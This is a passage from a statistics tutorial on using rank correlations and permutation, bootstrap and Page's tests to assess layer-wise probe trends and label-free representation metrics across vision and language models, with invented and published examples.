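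For example, if 20 of 1,000 shuffled curves had a tau of 0.82 or more, the p-value would be about 0.021. This would be far larger than the textbook value, because the shuffled curves would have the long drifts that correlated layers produce. The 100 null trajectories that Rahimimovassagh and colleagues generated for their onset rule could also provide 100 null taus without further training.

The null hypothesis of this test is that the labels are unrelated to the activations at every layer, which is not the same as the absence of a trend. If a probe's true accuracy is 70% at every layer, for example, there is no trend, but the null hypothesis is false. The shuffled curves vary around 50%, and their errors may be more or less strongly correlated across layers than those of the real curve, so the null distribution of tau could be too narrow or too wide. The test is most suitable for weak signals,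 where an apparent trend might be entirely noise.

Untrained networks provide a null distribution for a different claim, that training produced the trend. The researcher probes many random copies of the network, calculates a tau for each, and compares the trained network's tau with them. The random copies' taus need not centre on zero, because random layers can make the embeddings gradually harder to decode, as they did for place coordinates in the random copies of Pythia. Training might therefore not be the cause of a strong downward trend in a trained network.

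*Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression* (2026) made such a comparison for a transformer trained on a regression task. The predictions of linear probes on successive layers moved steadily closer to those of a standard statistical method. To check whether the probes had created this trend, the paper replaced the transformer's layers with random ones, once with the original probes and once with retrained ones. In both cases, the measure of similarity stayed near zero at every layer and the error close to its starting value. The contrast is clear enough that it hardly needs a test, but a p-value would require more random copies.

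### Intervals from resampled test items

A confidence interval for tau shows how much the trend might change with other test items. In the invented example, a researcher draws 200 sentences at random from the original 200, with replacement, so some occur several times and others not at all. Using the same resample for every layer preserves the correlation between layers. The researcher then recalculates the twelve accuracies and their tau, and repeats the whole procedure, including the draw, several thousand times. The middle 95% of the taus gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

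If the sentences are grouped into documents, the researcher should resample whole documents. The interval leaves out variation from the probes' training data unless the researcher resamples that data and retrains the probes.

When the trend is strong, the resampled taus tend to be closer to zero than the original, because resampling adds noise to already noisy scores and noise disturbs a strong order more often than it improves it. Most of the disturbance comes from layers on a plateau. In the invented example, layers 9 to 12 differ by only three points, so their order could easily change.

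Resampling layers can remove the trend that tau measures, so it is important to resample items instead. Butler tried a block bootstrap, which joins randomly chosen stretches of a series, on 100 observations with a real upward trend and a tau of 0.28. Because the blocks were in random order, the trend disappeared and the resampled taus averaged about zero. Two standard formulas corrected for this difference as if it were bias and gave intervals from about 0.40 to 0.73, which did not include the original tau.

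The slope of a straight line fitted by least squares has a simpler standard error. For each sentence, the result at each of the twelve layers is 1 if the probe is right and 0 if it is wrong. Fitting a line to each sentence's results gives 200 slopes, and their average is the slope of the accuracy curve. If the sentences are independent, the standard error of this average is the standard deviation of the 200 slopes divided by $\sqrt{200}$, no matter how the layers are correlated. In the invented example, the fitted slope is 1.61 points per layer. This method can test against a flat curve at 70% accuracy, which shuffled labels can't, but it measures only the linear part of the trend.

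### One trend for each model

These intervals all concern one trained network, so none of them supports a claim about networks in general. To make such a claim, a researcher can calculate one tau for each model or training run and test whether these values tend to be above zero. Correlation between the layers within a model doesn't invalidate this test, because each model contributes a single number.

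Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, used this design for image-recognition networks, with Spearman's rho in place of tau. They tested the networks on increasingly distorted images and calculated efficiency, slope and curvature from the pattern of classification errors. These three measures describe how a network trades accuracy against the amount of information it keeps.

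At five depths in each network (four in a few), they also measured how different the representations of 16 object categories were from one another. They correlated this difference with each of the three measures across levels of distortion to get an alignment score for each depth. They then calculated the rank correlation between depth and alignment for each of 14 models and applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the 14 correlations.

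| Measure | Median trend | 95% interval | Models with a positive trend | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 0.897 | 0.462 to 0.975 | 11 of 14 | 0.012 |
| Slope | 0.436 | 0.000 to 0.564 | 10 of 14 | 0.107 |
| Curvature | −0.766 | −0.923 to 0.167 | 4 of 14 | 0.107 |

With five depths, a single network's trend is significant at the 5% level only if the order is perfect, and with four it can't be significant at all. Fourteen networks together can still provide good evidence. It helps to look at the spread between models as well as the median, because the curvature result is compatible with no trend despite a seemingly strong median of −0.766.

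The efficiency result is less secure than it looks from its median. A test that used only the direction of the trends would give a two-sided p-value of 0.057, since 11 of the 14 are positive. The Wilcoxon test gives a smaller value because it also uses their sizes. The study's models may also not be fully independent, because they include close relatives, such as two versions of the same self-supervised network.

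The rise in alignment was also small, from a median of 0.93 at the earliest depth to 0.98 at the deepest. Caglar and colleagues interpret the trend as evidence that efficiency is related specifically to the deepest representations once accuracy is controlled for. They report accuracy-controlled correlations of 0.017 or less at the three shallower depths in the main text, but 0.16, 0.39 and 0.45 in the supplementary table. The trend test can't resolve the discrepancy, because a high rank correlation is compatible with either set of values.

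A study can use training runs with different random seeds instead of different models, in which case its conclusion is about one architecture and training procedure. A two-sided Wilcoxon test needs at least six runs to reach the 5% level, even if every run has a positive trend.

### Page's test for ordered conditions

Page's test, which Ellis Page published in 1963, combines the rankings from several models into one test of an order that the researcher predicted in advance. Each model ranks its own layers from lowest score to highest. If $R_j$ is the sum of the ranks that layer $j$ receives from $m$ models with $n$ layers each, the statistic is

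$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{n} j\,R_j$$

A steady rise gives the deepest layers the highest ranks and makes $L$ large. Under the null hypothesis, $L$ has mean $mn(n+1)^2/4$ and variance $mn^2(n+1)^2(n-1)/144$.

Suppose that four models with five layers each have the following ranks.

| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.0 |
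| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.9 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 19 | |

Here $L$ is 216, with an expected value of 180 and a standard deviation of 10, so $z$ is 3.6 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.0002. The same z-score follows from the average Spearman correlation, $\bar\rho$, because

$$z = \bar\rho\,\sqrt{m(n-1)}$$

and $0.9 \times \sqrt{16} = 3.6$. Page's test is therefore a test of whether the average rho is above zero. It uses only the order within each model, so a model with high scores at every layer has no more influence than the others.

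The factor $n-1$ in the formula comes from the null hypothesis that every order of the layers is equally likely within each model. The Mann-Kendall test makes the same assumption, and correlation between neighbouring layers violates it here too. Probing 20 layers instead of five would more than double the z-score for the same average rho, even if the extra layers were nearly copies of those already probed.

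A Wilcoxon test on the four correlations doesn't assume that the layers are exchangeable, but its smallest possible one-sided p-value is $1/2^4$, or 0.0625. Most of the apparent strength of the result from Page's test therefore comes from that assumption. When layers are correlated, adding models is the safer way to strengthen the result.

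## Rank correlations across models

Probing research also uses rank correlations in which each data point is a whole model or one layer of a model. They measure how closely a ranking by some quantity, such as a score that takes little compute, matches the ranking by probe accuracy.

Ranks suit this question because the quantities have different scales. One metric might run from 1 to 2,000 and probe accuracy from 50% to 70%, with no reason to expect a linear relationship between them. Researchers also often want only to pick the better of two models. But an accurate ranking does not show how well the chosen model will perform. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, a 2024 benchmark of self-supervised models, found that tests on the training domain can predict how methods rank on other datasets, but not their absolute performance there.

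### LiDAR and later tests

Self-supervised vision models learn from images without labels, often by giving similar representations to altered versions of the same image. Researchers usually judge them by the accuracy of a linear probe trained on a labeled dataset. *LiDAR* (Thilak, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a score that needs no labels and tested whether the score predicts this accuracy.

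An earlier label-free score, RankMe, measures how many directions the representations spread over. It divides the singular values of the matrix of representations by their sum to get shares $p_i$, and computes

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

If $k$ directions have equal shares and the rest have none, the result is $k$. The weakness of this score is that it also counts directions that contain only noise. LiDAR therefore treats each image as a class of its own, with its altered versions as the members. It calculates the covariance between the averages of different images, $\Sigma_b$, and the covariance among versions of the same image, $\Sigma_w$. It then applies the formula above to the eigenvalues of

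$$\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2}$$

A direction has a large eigenvalue only if different images differ along it much more than versions of one image do.

Thilak and colleagues trained many models with each of several methods, varying settings such as the learning rate, and compared only models trained with the same method. The table gives Kendall's tau between each score and linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet. The middle column is for RankMe calculated on altered images, as LiDAR is.

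| Training method | RankMe | RankMe, altered images | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, grid search | 0.583 | 0.751 | 0.816 |
| I-JEPA, random settings | 0.831 | 0.899 | 0.843 |
| data2vec | 0.224 | 0.280 | 0.553 |
| VICReg | 0.206 | 0.379 | 0.811 |
| SimCLR | 0.498 | 0.576 | 0.817 |

LiDAR had the highest tau in four of the five rows. In the row with random settings, RankMe on altered images had a higher tau, but the model it ranked first had a probe accuracy of 53.4%, compared with 61.2% for the model LiDAR ranked first and 69.0% for the best model available. Tau counts every pair equally, so it can be high even when the top-ranked model is a poor one. If a metric orders 20 models perfectly except that it ranks the worst one first, only 19 of the 190 pairs are wrong and tau is still 0.8. A paper about choosing models should report the accuracy of the chosen model as well as tau.

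The VICReg result depends on which part of the network the score is calculated from. Thilak and colleagues used the same representations as the probe. LiDAR did much worse on the outputs of the extra layers that VICReg adds for training, and in some cases its correlation with probe accuracy was negative. Their printed formula for tau, $|C-D|/(C+D)$, would make a negative correlation look positive, because it gives a perfectly reversed metric a tau of 1. *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning* (2025), which uses tau to compare training checkpoints, gives the signed formula.

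*IdEst* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) tested LiDAR on new sets of models. The paper's own score, also called IdEst, estimates the intrinsic dimension of the representations, roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe where the data lie. With IdEst, they chose the model with the lowest estimated dimension. The table shows the ImageNet probe accuracy of the model chosen using each score from all the settings tried.

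| Training method | Worst and best model (%) | RankMe's choice (%) | LiDAR's choice (%) | IdEst's choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 37.5, 69.1 | 69.1 | 65.0 | 65.5 |
| DINO | 48.4, 69.1 | 63.6 | 65.5 | 65.5 |
| I-JEPA | 49.0, 66.5 | 61.9 | 63.4 | 66.4 |

Selecting models by LiDAR gave better results than selecting by RankMe for DINO and I-JEPA, but not for VICReg, where LiDAR's advantage in tau had been largest in 2023. The VICReg result is weak evidence against LiDAR because each selection is a single outcome from one set of models. Mordacq and colleagues call LiDAR a strong baseline when the image augmentations used in training are available.

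Another comparison covered 33 published models from 14 methods. LiDAR had avoided comparing models across methods because methods differ in how they alter images. Tau between intrinsic dimension and probe accuracy was about −0.6, so the model with the lower dimension was more accurate in about 80% of pairs. Models trained on images with captions deviated most visibly from the trend.

### Pooling model families

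Comparing models from different families can give a correlation that doesn't hold within any one family. In this invented example, there are three families of three models each.

| Family | Metric | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 63, 62, 61 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 73, 72, 71 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 83, 82, 81 |

A higher metric always goes with a lower accuracy within each family, where tau is −1, but with a higher accuracy between families. Of the 36 pairs of models, the 27 from different families are concordant and the 9 from the same family are discordant, so the pooled tau is (27 − 9)/36, or 0.5. Spearman's rho is higher, at 0.8, because the reversals move each model by at most two places.

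Without ties, the pooled tau is always a weighted average,

$$\tau_{\text{pooled}} = w\,\tau_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,\tau_{\text{between}}$$

where $w$ is the share of pairs that come from the same family, here one quarter. This share shrinks as the number of families grows. With ten families of ten models, it is only 9%, so the same pattern would give a pooled tau of 0.82.

The relevant tau depends on the decision. The metric is a good guide for choosing between families A and C, but following it within family A would mean picking the worst model.

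Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, found large differences between pooled and within-group correlations in real data. They compared label-free scores, which did not include LiDAR, with probe accuracy for 260 vision models. These are Spearman correlations for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes.

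| Models | RankMe | RankMe divided by vector length | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.24 | −0.14 | −0.60 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.82 | 0.27 | −0.81 |
| RegNet | 0.90 | −0.54 | −0.56 |
| ResNet | 0.84 | −0.42 | −0.06 |
| Vision transformer | 0.60 | 0.11 | −0.56 |

RankMe correlates weakly with accuracy when all models are pooled, but strongly within every architecture. Intrinsic dimension correlates with accuracy in the pooled set, but has almost no correlation with it among ResNets.

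Even within an architecture, differences in model size can produce a correlation. RankMe can't exceed the length of the representation vector, and larger models tend to have longer vectors and higher accuracy. Dividing RankMe by vector length changed its correlation with accuracy among RegNets from 0.90 to −0.54. RankMe may therefore mostly measure model size, which researchers can look up without computing anything. Arputharaj and colleagues controlled for the number of parameters and found that intrinsic dimension still correlated significantly with accuracy on five of six datasets.

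The choice of probe can also create a correlation. The condition number (the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest) had a correlation of 0.33 with accuracy on CIFAR-100 when the probe was a least-squares classifier, but 0.04 when it was a nearest-neighbour classifier. Arputharaj and colleagues attribute most of the condition number's apparent predictive power to the least-squares calculation, which is sensitive to it.

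Across models, as across layers, a rank correlation can miss a pattern that peaks in the middle. The α-ReQ score is an exponent that measures how steeply variance falls from the highest-variance direction to the lowest, and its proponents argued that representations are best when it is close to 1. If so, accuracy should rise with the exponent below 1 and fall above it. Arputharaj and colleagues tested this by splitting the models at 1. On CIFAR-100, the correlation between the exponent and accuracy was −0.54 below 1 and 0.07 above it, which contradicts the prediction.

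Pooling language models from different families causes a similar problem. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that loss on generic text poorly predicted how such models ranked on benchmark tasks. A combination of a few token-level statistics reached a Spearman correlation of 0.91 on one held-out benchmark.

### The granulated Kendall coefficient

Researchers who train their own models can compare models that differ in only one respect. Yiding Jiang and colleagues proposed a version of tau for these comparisons in their work on predicting generalisation, the gap between a network's performance on training and test data. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) explains the method.

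Suppose that the models cover every combination of several hyperparameters, such as learning rate and batch size. For hyperparameter $i$, the researcher sorts the models into groups that share all other settings, calculates tau in each group, and averages the results:

$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{|M_i|}\sum_{m \in M_i} \tau(\text{models with the other settings fixed at } m)$$

Here $M_i$ is the set of all combinations of the other settings. The average of $\psi_i$ over all hyperparameters summarises the metric's performance.

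For example, eight models might combine two learning rates, two batch sizes and two optimisers. A metric might correctly rank the four models with the better learning rate above the other four, but reverse the true order within each group. Then 16 pairs are concordant and 12 are discordant, so the ordinary tau is 0.14. The granulated coefficient is 1 for learning rate, −1 for batch size and −1 for optimiser, with an average of −0.33. These three values show that the metric ranks models correctly only by learning rate.

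Thilak and colleagues report a separate tau for each of the four hyperparameters in their I-JEPA grid search, which allows a similar calculation. For RankMe, the four values are 0.68, 0.50, 0.29 and 0.42. Their average is 0.47, compared with 0.58 when all the models are pooled. For LiDAR, the average is 0.80, almost the same as the pooled value of 0.82. Pooling therefore overstated how well RankMe ranks models that differ in one setting.

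The granulated coefficient needs a full grid of models, whereas published models usually differ in many ways at once. If each hyperparameter has only two values, each group contains a single pair of models and its tau can only be 1 or −1, so a few noisy accuracies can change the result. The coefficient also weights every hyperparameter equally, even one that affects accuracy so little that the order of the models is mostly noise.

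Varying one setting at a time can also make the test too artificial. Thilak and colleagues point out that the settings held fixed are usually already well tuned, so they added the random search, in which RankMe did much better.

Finally, the coefficient is still a rank correlation, so it can't show that the metric affects the generalisation gap. A higher learning rate, for example, could change both. Jiang and colleagues therefore also measured how much information the direction of change in the metric gives about the direction of change in the gap, given the values of two hyperparameters. They repeated this for every pair of hyperparameters and kept the lowest value. This test is stricter, but it can't rule out a common cause outside the recorded hyperparameters.

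### Signs that change between datasets

A correlation across models can also depend on the dataset used for probing. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, tested how much a probe's accuracy depends on which activations it can use, across 170 vision models. Raju trained probes on 100 random halves of each model's activations and used the standard deviation of the probes' accuracies as the outcome.

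The predictor was a label-free score called Shesha. It splits the activations into two random halves, uses each half to calculate the distances between all pairs of images, and correlates the two sets of distances. It then averages the correlation over 30 splits. A high score means that images close together in one half tend to be close together in the other, so one might expect probes on different halves to have similar accuracies and the score to correlate negatively with spread.

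| Dataset | Spearman's rho | Controlling for LogME |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | −0.690 | −0.454 |
| DTD (textures) | −0.405 | −0.371 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.337 | −0.513 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.294 | −0.318 |
| Oxford Pets | −0.117 | −0.352 |
| Flowers-102 | 0.379 | 0.087 |

On Flowers-102, models with more stable distances had more variable probes. The sign of the correlation also depended on probe accuracy. When Raju divided the models into three nearly equal groups by average probe accuracy, the Flowers-102 correlation was −0.343 in the lowest group, 0.326 in the middle and 0.346 in the highest. Each group had only 56 or 57 models, and Raju treats this breakdown as descriptive.

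The second column of results suggests that the positive correlation may be due to differences in LogME, which estimates how well a linear model on the activations can account for the dataset's labels. If the labels are easy to predict from almost any half of the activations, the probes are all accurate and their accuracies can't vary much. On Flowers-102, DINOv2, a family of self-supervised models, had the lowest Shesha score of 36 families, the highest LogME and the smallest spread in probe accuracy. Controlling for LogME reduced the positive correlation to 0.087, which is not significant.

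A researcher who had used only EuroSAT or only Flowers-102 would have drawn the opposite conclusion about Shesha. Using several datasets guards against this, but results from six datasets with the same 170 models are not independent. For example, Shesha ranked the models in almost the same order on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a correlation of 0.95.

### Depth as a confounder

Some studies treat each layer as a data point, which adds depth as a common cause. If both a metric and probe accuracy rise with depth in every model, pooling the layers gives a high correlation even if the metric doesn't distinguish between models at the same depth. Layer number would predict probe accuracy about as well as the metric does, so it is a natural baseline.

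A partial correlation removes the part of a relationship that a third variable explains. For quantities $x$ and $y$ and layer number $z$, it is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If $x$ and $y$ each correlate at 0.8 with depth and are otherwise unrelated, they correlate at 0.64 with each other, and their partial correlation controlling for depth is zero.

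*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports a rank correlation of 0.777 between the accuracy of the logit lens at a layer and the effect of adding a steering vector at that layer. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate layer and checks whether the top-scoring token is the right answer. The correlation uses 130 data points from a single model, Gemma-2-2B, with one point for each of its 26 layers in each of five concept families. The drop from 0.777 to the partial correlation of 0.507 does not measure the effect of depth, because the first figure is a rank correlation and the second is a Pearson correlation.

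The partial correlation also varied between concept families, from 0.372 for geography (not significant) to 0.869 for sequences such as the days of the week.

These curves are also far from straight, and the control for layer number removes only a straight-line trend. Logit-lens accuracy was zero from layer 0 to layer 15 in all five families and rose sharply near the end. If two quantities both jump from 0 to 1 at layer 18, their partial correlation is 1, even though the shared jump is the only evidence for a connection. The paper's shuffles within concept families don't solve this, because they break the correlation between layers.

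A separate analysis avoids most of these problems by using one data point per concept. For 24 concepts with matched formats, the paper correlated the highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer with the largest steering effect at any layer. The rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts with almost no logit-lens accuracy and almost no steering effect. Without them, it was about 0.5 in two smaller models and 0.84 or more in three others.

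Ordinary probe accuracy would have been a poor guide to the best layer for steering. A trained linear probe exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect.

### Choosing the unit of analysis

Models from one family often share an architecture, training data and code, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models. The p-value of a rank correlation doesn't account for this if it is calculated as though every model were independent.

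The effective sample size depends on how alike family members are in both quantities, since similarity in only one of them can't create a false correlation. With $n$ models in families of $m$, it is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

where $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the correlations between members of the same family in each quantity. Raju's 170 models belong to 36 families, or about 4.7 models per family. If both correlations were 0.8, the models would be worth about 50 independent ones. The p-value for CIFAR-10, where rho is −0.294, would rise from 0.0001 to about 0.04. Counting each family as one observation would raise it to about 0.08. The EuroSAT result would remain clearly significant either way.

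Arputharaj and colleagues grouped models with the same base architecture, vector length and training objective, drew whole groups at random with replacement, and recalculated the correlation. They repeated this 1,000 times to get standard errors and p-values that account for similarity between models in the same group. The method needs a reasonable number of groups, because resampling only three or four gives a poor estimate of how much groups vary.

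A permutation test shows how limited the evidence is when there are few model families. How to shuffle the values depends on the claim, as it does for documents and tokens. A researcher testing whether a metric ranks families correctly moves each family's metric values as a block. Testing whether it ranks models within a family requires shuffling the values inside each family, which assumes that the family's members are exchangeable.

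In the invented example with nine models, the standard one-sided p-value for the pooled tau of 0.5 is 0.038. But three families have only six possible orders, so shuffling whole families can't give a p-value below 1/6, or about 0.17. Shuffling within families gives 216 arrangements, and only one reverses the order in all three families, so that reversal has a p-value of 0.005. The nine models are much better evidence that the metric fails within families than that it works between them. Showing at the 5% level that a metric ranks families correctly requires at least four families, however many models each contains.
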